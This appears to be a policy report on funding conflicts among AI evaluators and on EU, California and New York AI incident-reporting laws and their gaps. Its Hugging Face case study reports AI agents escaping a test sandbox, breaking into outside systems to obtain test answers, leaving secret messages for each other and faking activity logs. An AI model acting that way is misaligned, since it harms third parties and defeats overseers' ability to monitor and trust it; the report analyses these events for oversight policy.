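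In a March report, METR (2026) also reviewed earlier redactions, comparing Anthropic's published assessment of one model with the original and judging both the scope of the cuts and the reasons for them. A repository that holds confidential logs could ask an outside reader to review its redactions in the same way.

OpenAI's terms limit what evaluators can publish even before any redactions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will study at least one. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public therefore wouldn't know if the most worrying behaviour occurred only in an internal model, though the board would.

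Apollo Research faces a different restriction. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This keeps unverified rumors out of the report, but if an employee reveals a problem that left no other evidence, Apollo can't report it unless OpenAI confirms it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the deal.

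Companies can also exert control by delaying publication. OpenAI can ask assessors to postpone it, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems first. A delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, so Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats security holes with a specific fix separately from the larger group of behavioural flaws, such as a model that harms its users' wellbeing. A harm repository could allow a short delay for security holes of this kind and none for behavioural flaws. At Anthropic, METR published a week after its access ended, so the company's review can't have delayed publication for long.

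Critics say the access OpenAI gives assessors falls short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

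Money plays a small direct part in these arrangements. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But evaluators also need access, which only the developers can grant. Transluce must ask OpenAI for anything beyond the agreed material, and it hopes to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, though the two haven't settled the terms. It therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI while writing its first report. Transluce plans to publish which requests OpenAI refused, which at least gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse.

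Goodfire's position is more delicate. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly declined. A repository's conflict rules should cover donations as well as offers to buy the organization that runs it or hire its staff. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally.

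### What disclosure can do

Disclosure is the cheapest safeguard, but also the easiest to do badly. Three quarters of the passive smoking reviews in the BMJ report didn't disclose who funded them. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* found that only 20 of the 95 statin trials that declared industry money described the sponsor's role. In 19 of those 20, the sponsor had a role such as supplying the drug, analysing data or helping to prepare the article.

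Even full disclosure of funding doesn't remove the bias. The Cochrane comparison depends on trials that declared their funders, and the results of those trials still favoured their sponsors. Publishing a study's protocol doesn't seem to be enough either. Among the most cited trials, results favoured the sponsor in 90% of those with a public protocol and 84% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance.

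Disclosing funding lets other people measure how it affects findings. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out that researchers can divide trials by funder because most trial reports name their funder. Researchers could study an AI harm repository in the same way if it listed every sponsor, payment, supplier and access right, with dates. They would also need to know who the sponsors' customers are, as the AI Incident Database's arrangement with compliance firms illustrates.

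### Caps and pooled money

A funding cap limits the share of a budget that one organisation may provide. It would make a funder's departure easier to survive, but there is little evidence that it protects findings. None of these studies tested whether a sponsor with a 10% share has less effect than one with a 50% share. The closest comparison is between trials with mixed funding (80%) and those with industry money alone (92%), and both figures are high.

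The AI cases also suggest that a cap on funding doesn't necessarily limit a company's special access. Limiting OpenAI to 20% of Epoch's income wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from seeing the FrontierMath solutions. Meta's advantage on Chatbot Arena came from testing 27 versions, regardless of how much it paid.

In a pooled fund, several funders contribute and someone else decides how to spend the money. No single company controlled the Council for Tobacco Research, which was funded this way, but the companies all wanted the public to doubt that smoking was harmful. The Health Effects Institute pooled money from funders with opposing interests. This contrast fits the theory that depending on several funders is safe only when their interests differ. For an AI harm repository, capping developers' combined share of funding would therefore protect independence more than capping each developer's share.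 The rest should come from organizations that benefit from accurate records, such as insurers, hospitals and public bodies.

Two institutions are too few to prove that opposing funders made the difference. HEI also had separate committees and routinely published everything. If a repository copied only HEI's funding split, both sides might try to influence the same editor.

Governments may fund evaluators in future. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators, including their funding and independence. Because Anthropic would be proposing how the evaluators of its own models are paid, the proposal deserves the same scrutiny as any other sponsor's terms.

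### The right to publish

A guaranteed right to publish directly addresses the suppression that Turner's team measured. Without a written guarantee, sponsors often keep control. Devji and Busse describe agreements restricting academic authors' independence as common in sponsored trials.

Exceptions can weaken a right to publish. In its work at Anthropic, METR could publish its conclusions but little of the best evidence for them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies likewise approved which non-public information METR could publish. Such limits may be tolerable for an expert judgement about risk, since readers can weigh METR's reputation, but they work less well for an incident record, whose value lies in the details. If a record disclosed only that a medical AI had caused serious harm and kept the evidence confidential, a hospital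 would have almost nothing to act on.

Someone outside the company also needs to decide what is redacted. Anthropic decides what falls within its own categories. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute to executives and then to the foundation's safety committee, which is more independent than a manager but still part of the same organisation. A repository could instead name an outside arbiter before accepting any logs, and set a deadline after which it would publish the record without the disputed passage.

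It could also mark every redaction in the record itself, with the company's name, the category it cited and the date. Readers would learn little from one redaction, but if a company cited "trade secret" in 40 of its 50 records while its competitors cited it in five, researchers would know to examine that company's redactions.

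## Incident reports that AI laws send to governments

A repository can see a company's private logs only if the company agrees, but a law can require the company to report incidents. The European Union, California and New York have passed such laws. The reports go to government offices, though, and the public will see very little of them.

### Who must report, and how quickly

The EU's AI Act has two reporting channels. One is for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Providers of these systems must tell a national supervisory authority about any "serious incident". As Sidhu and colleagues explain, this means an event that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. Near misses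 don't count as serious incidents. Providers have two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten days for a death and 15 days for anything else.

There will probably be very few reports through this channel for a while. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

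The other channel covers the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind behind popular chatbots. Their developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives these as five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

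California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027. Both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and both require developers to report "critical safety incidents". The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lists four kinds:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this results in death or injury.
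- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means a single event, such as an attack with a biological weapon, in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

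California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Illinois has passed a law that uses the same definition and New York's 72-hour limit, and it also takes effect in 2027 (Fischer and Presta, 2026, in *AI Goes Off Script*).

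The state reports need to contain only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether the company was using the model internally. Neither state requires a developer to attach logs or explain the cause, so a report could meet the legal requirements without helping anyone prevent the next incident.

### What the public gets to see

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California | New York |
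|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the reports | National authorities | The AI Office | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Can the public see them? | No public register | No public register | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt from the public records law |
| Promised summary | None | None | Yearly, from 1 January 2027 | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |
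| Sharing with other governments | Possible under confidentiality agreements | Possible under confidentiality agreements | With the federal government, if the state chooses | With other government bodies, if the office chooses |

Journalists in California and New York can't get these reports through a records request. California's exemption also covers reports from AI companies' employees, according to the copy of the law at Counsel Stack. New York's exemption still applies when the office passes a report to another agency, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

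People can request documents from EU institutions, but the general access rules have exceptions for commercial interests and investigations. Even basic facts can be hard to get. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that took over a disused German wiki, but wouldn't say when it received the report, so outsiders couldn't judge whether OpenAI had reported without undue delay.

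California's first summary is due to the governor and the Legislature in less than four weeks, and the state's online list of agency reports has a space for a link to it (State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The law requires the summary to combine the incidents, leave out names and omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York's summaries will follow the same rules.

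Such a summary might list two incidents involving deception, but a hospital reading it couldn't tell whether the model it uses was involved. Only a few companies train models this large, so officials may have to remove even more detail to keep the companies anonymous.

Other governments may also learn little. California must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before passing on a report, while New York's office can choose whether to consider them. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) criticises some state laws for restricting what officials can share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use. It argues that most of the cost of reporting comes from producing the information, so leaving that information with a state agency that can't act on it is wasteful.

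### The Hugging Face breach

In summer 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, and had switched off some of their safety filters. The agents got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI said its agents were responsible.

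An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. No deaths or injuries were reported, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the rule on deception could have applied.

Arnold and Llerena examined that rule in July and found it uncertain whether each part applied. The agents had bypassed restrictions, but it wasn't clear that they had tried to hide this from OpenAI. The condition about tests was easier to meet, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the exclusion for tests more broadly. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

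The evidence of deception became stronger in late August, when an investigation by METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make California's position harder to defend, though the state could still argue that the breach didn't show a higher risk of catastrophe.

The rule also requires a developer to know too much before it has to report. Often only an investigation can show whether a model was deceiving people or has become more dangerous. Arnold and Llerena point out that reporting is supposed to produce this information. A company that investigates less thoroughly may find fewer incidents it has to report.

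The EU learned more because OpenAI notified the AI Office, although lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta say there is doubt because the breach caused none of the four kinds of harm in the Act, and the Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count isn't binding. The Next Web adds that the duty begins only when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was unreleased.

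The AI Office decided that OpenAI's disclosures weren't enough and asked for more information. It sent a similar request to Anthropic, whose model had gained access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Office can also demand access to models and order a company to reduce risks. But it doesn't have to order an independent investigation, and developers don't have to share the lessons with each other, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the research organisation GovAI. European officials could therefore learn what went wrong while other AI companies repeated the mistake.

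METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI let them. The company limited them to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity weeks earlier. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Their report gave a useful account of what the agents did but did not establish what the company's managers knew and when.

Other incidents exposed further weaknesses. Outside researchers found the agents on the German wiki, where they had been active for two months and written about 18,000 posts. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to the country's public health insurer, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal EU report on another incident, known as RubyGems (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas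 signalé un incident de sécurité*).

Fischer and Presta conclude that no case of an AI agent breaking into another organisation's systems has clearly met the states' definition of a critical safety incident. California's first summary could therefore list zero incidents for a year in which newspapers reported several such cases.

### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI published seven recommendations in September 2026. The Hugging Face breach shows why each might help.

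| Recommendation | Why it would have mattered |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The breach caused no death or injury |
| Include incidents during training, testing and internal use | The agents escaped from an internal test |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI decided what investigators could examine |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their developers | The public learned of the attack five days before learning whose agents were behind it |
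| Specify which data developers must keep | The agents had faked some of their logs |
| Test safe harbours for early, honest reports | Other companies may have kept similar breaches quiet |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies follow them, and share the lessons | Current rules don't ensure that other developers learn from the breach |

Including near misses would add the most to what a government knows, but they also need the most careful definition. Agents may try to get around restrictions thousands of times during testing. If a developer had to report each attempt, officials would struggle to find the important ones. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine less urgent events in regular reports. After a serious event, a company could send a brief notice at once and the details later.

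*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) summarises a memo that researchers at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab wrote for New York. The researchers argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor measure of how risky an AI agent is. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the state laws even if a company lets it make payments without supervision. They would instead consider how independently the agent acts, where people use it and which tools it can control.

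They also want both a model's developer and the companies that build and run products on it to report incidents. This matters most for open models, which anyone can download. If a clinic runs an open model on its own computers and the model gives dangerous advice, the developer may never find out.

Matias and Zhang warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend systems that make reporting cheaper, and strong standards for documenting and limiting conflicts of interest. One shared form for New York, California and the EU would reduce paperwork. A conflict-of-interest rule could require every investigator to disclose payments from the company and any topics they had agreed to leave out, as METR and Redwood had at OpenAI.

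The memo's proposals would cover far more companies than the current laws do, including small ones without lawyers. A shared form would help, but the researchers also say that some training methods reward models for misleading the people who test or investigate them. A company could therefore fill in the form honestly and still report a false explanation.

At the federal level, The Future Society, a nonprofit, wants a national database. According to Bloomberg Government, its plan would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials. Companies could choose whether to report near misses and everyday failures. An earlier proposal from an advocacy group would have made all reporting voluntary (Robusto, 2025, *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*). The Future Society's plan would probably collect more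 of the worst cases, but it would give companies little new reason to report the rest.

Congress is considering broader bills besides H.R. 9333, the federal reporting bill from June. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, covers incident reporting. None of the major proposals had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

A federal reporting law could also change what the states receive. California and New York may both let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of their own. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California's law doesn't. If federal reporting replaced California's, the state might have almost nothing to put in its yearly summary, and one government would hold most of the information, a danger that the near-lapse of CVE made clear.

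### Liability and safe harbours

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that a broad reporting duty would be cumbersome and might not produce useful information. He would limit the duty to critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also warned that reports could lead to lawsuits.

Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society replied that reporting could help a company in court by giving it evidence that it had learned from other companies' failures and acted reasonably. This seems right for a company that fixed a problem quickly, but it is less reassuring for one whose report shows that it ignored a warning for six weeks.

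The laws' penalties may be too small to overcome this fear. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will discover an incident it hasn't reported. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, so the company's expected fine for staying silent is at most $100,000. It would save money by staying silent if reporting added $2 million to its expected legal costs. If the same company had a turnover of €20 billion, the EU could fine it up to €600 million, which makes the expected fine up to €60 million at the same odds. Actual fines would usually be lower, though a cover-up could also damage the company's reputation.

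New York's law gives developers another reason to hesitate before reporting an incident. The office that receives reports must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own published safety rules. An honest report about an AI agent's escape could show that the developer broke those rules.

The exemptions from public records laws keep the public from requesting a report, but they don't stop the state from using it against the company or a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy.

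A safe harbour would deal with the problem directly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, suggested protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI now recommends a trial. The details would matter a great deal:

- **Protect the report, but not the harm.** A victim's lawyer couldn't use the report in court, but could still sue and obtain the original logs.
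- **Set a deadline.** A company that waited until a newspaper called would get no protection.
- **Exclude deliberate wrongdoing and false reports.** Otherwise a company could file a misleading report to protect itself.
- **Cover employees.** Their employer couldn't dismiss or sue them for reporting in good faith.

Too much legal protection for companies that report incidents would be unfair to the people harmed, who might need the report to prove what happened. It could also make companies less careful if reporting a failure quickly spared them most of the consequences. Too little protection would leave reporting as risky as it is now. Officials could first test the protection on near misses, which usually have no victim whose lawsuit it could weaken, and compare the number and quality of reports before and after.

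Experience with the aviation system suggests that who receives the reports also matters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine safety-critical industries and discusses how systems run by regulators differ from those run by other government agencies. An AI law could send reports of serious harm to a regulator and reports of near misses to a separate host.

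A company can't be relied on to report an incident that its managers want to hide, so it matters whether employees can safely report it themselves. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at the companies it covers, but the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Commission has launched a confidential tool for AI workers to report illegal conduct (Fortune (2026)).

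### How a government could bend the record

Lawmakers can limit what official incident records contain by narrowing the duty to report. California's lawmakers weakened a duty to report hacking so that it applied only when someone was physically hurt, while New York's original bill also covered incidents with only the potential for serious harm (San Francisco Public Press). New York then adopted California's definition and cut its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. These changes made it easier to comply with both laws, but they also mean that neither state will receive reports of many incidents that could have caused serious harm.

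The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful activities of the federal government. An accident during a lawful military use of AI might therefore not count, however many people it harmed. There may be good security reasons to handle such cases separately, but readers of the yearly summary wouldn't know they were missing.

Officials also decide how to apply the definition. California's reports go to an office under Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 and later signed SB 53. His administration has an interest in showing that the law he chose works, and a company the office regulates might be an important employer or donor. There is no evidence that politics affected the decision on Hugging Face, and Arnold and Llerena had independently reached a similar view. But nobody outside the government can check the office's decisions about incidents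 that never become public.

New York's office is funded in a better way than most records that depend on governments. Large developers must share the cost of running it, so a state budget dispute is less likely to close it. Unlike sponsors, these developers can't stop paying because they dislike a finding, but they can still lobby for a smaller office or a law that reduces its duties.

Staffing limits what even a powerful office can do. When the EU gained its new powers over general-purpose models, the unit responsible had 36 people, according to The Next Web, and the Commission was hiring 38 more for the AI Office. If posts stay empty, an office may accept a company's explanation because it has too few investigators to test it, which would also weaken the record.

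The last form of control is deciding what to release. A phrase like "public safety" can justify removing an embarrassing failure as well as instructions that would help a criminal. New York's office may be able to reduce this problem because it can make rules that require more publication. For example, it could require developers to publish a short account of each incident after 60 days unless the office gave a written reason for delay.

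### Why official records still need independent ones

Official records can't replace independent repositories because they cover much less of the problem. A law firm's invented citations or a biased credit-scoring system would never count as a critical safety incident in California. GovAI found that the public had learned about even the dramatic failures of 2026 from independent researchers, AI companies, the attacked organisations and government evaluators.

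CSET argues for combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, which would make each set of records more useful. At present it is easier to get information to governments than from them. California and New York let members of the public report incidents, so an editor at the AI Incident Database could send in every case that might qualify. The state offices may review these reports but don't have to.

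For a repository to use official records, governments would need to release the date, developer, model and kind of harm for each incident. They could withhold technical details that would help an attacker. Starting with security incidents, as McGregor advises, would be easier for companies to accept, but many of the resulting reports would be ones that governments have the strongest reasons to keep secret.

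An independent repository can already act as a check on the official summary. If the repository lists six AI breakouts in a year and the summary lists none, either the reporting threshold is too high or companies aren't reporting. A reader with only the summary might conclude that there had been no breakouts.

Two lists can also help estimate how many incidents both have missed. Suppose a government holds 20 reports, a repository lists 30 incidents of the same kind, and 10 appear in both. The repository has found half of the government's cases. If it is equally good at finding the others, its 30 incidents are half of the total, so there were about 60. The general formula is:

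estimated total = (official reports × repository incidents) ÷ incidents in both

Together the lists contain 40 different incidents, so about 20 would be missing from both. The real number is probably higher, because famous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate.

Nobody outside the government can do this calculation from anonymous summaries, because they can't match the cases. But a state office could compare its reports with the AI Incident Database's public download and publish the number of incidents that appear in both, without naming any company. An outside auditor with access to both lists would need to check the matching, since an office that wanted its record to look complete could count doubtful matches as the same incident.
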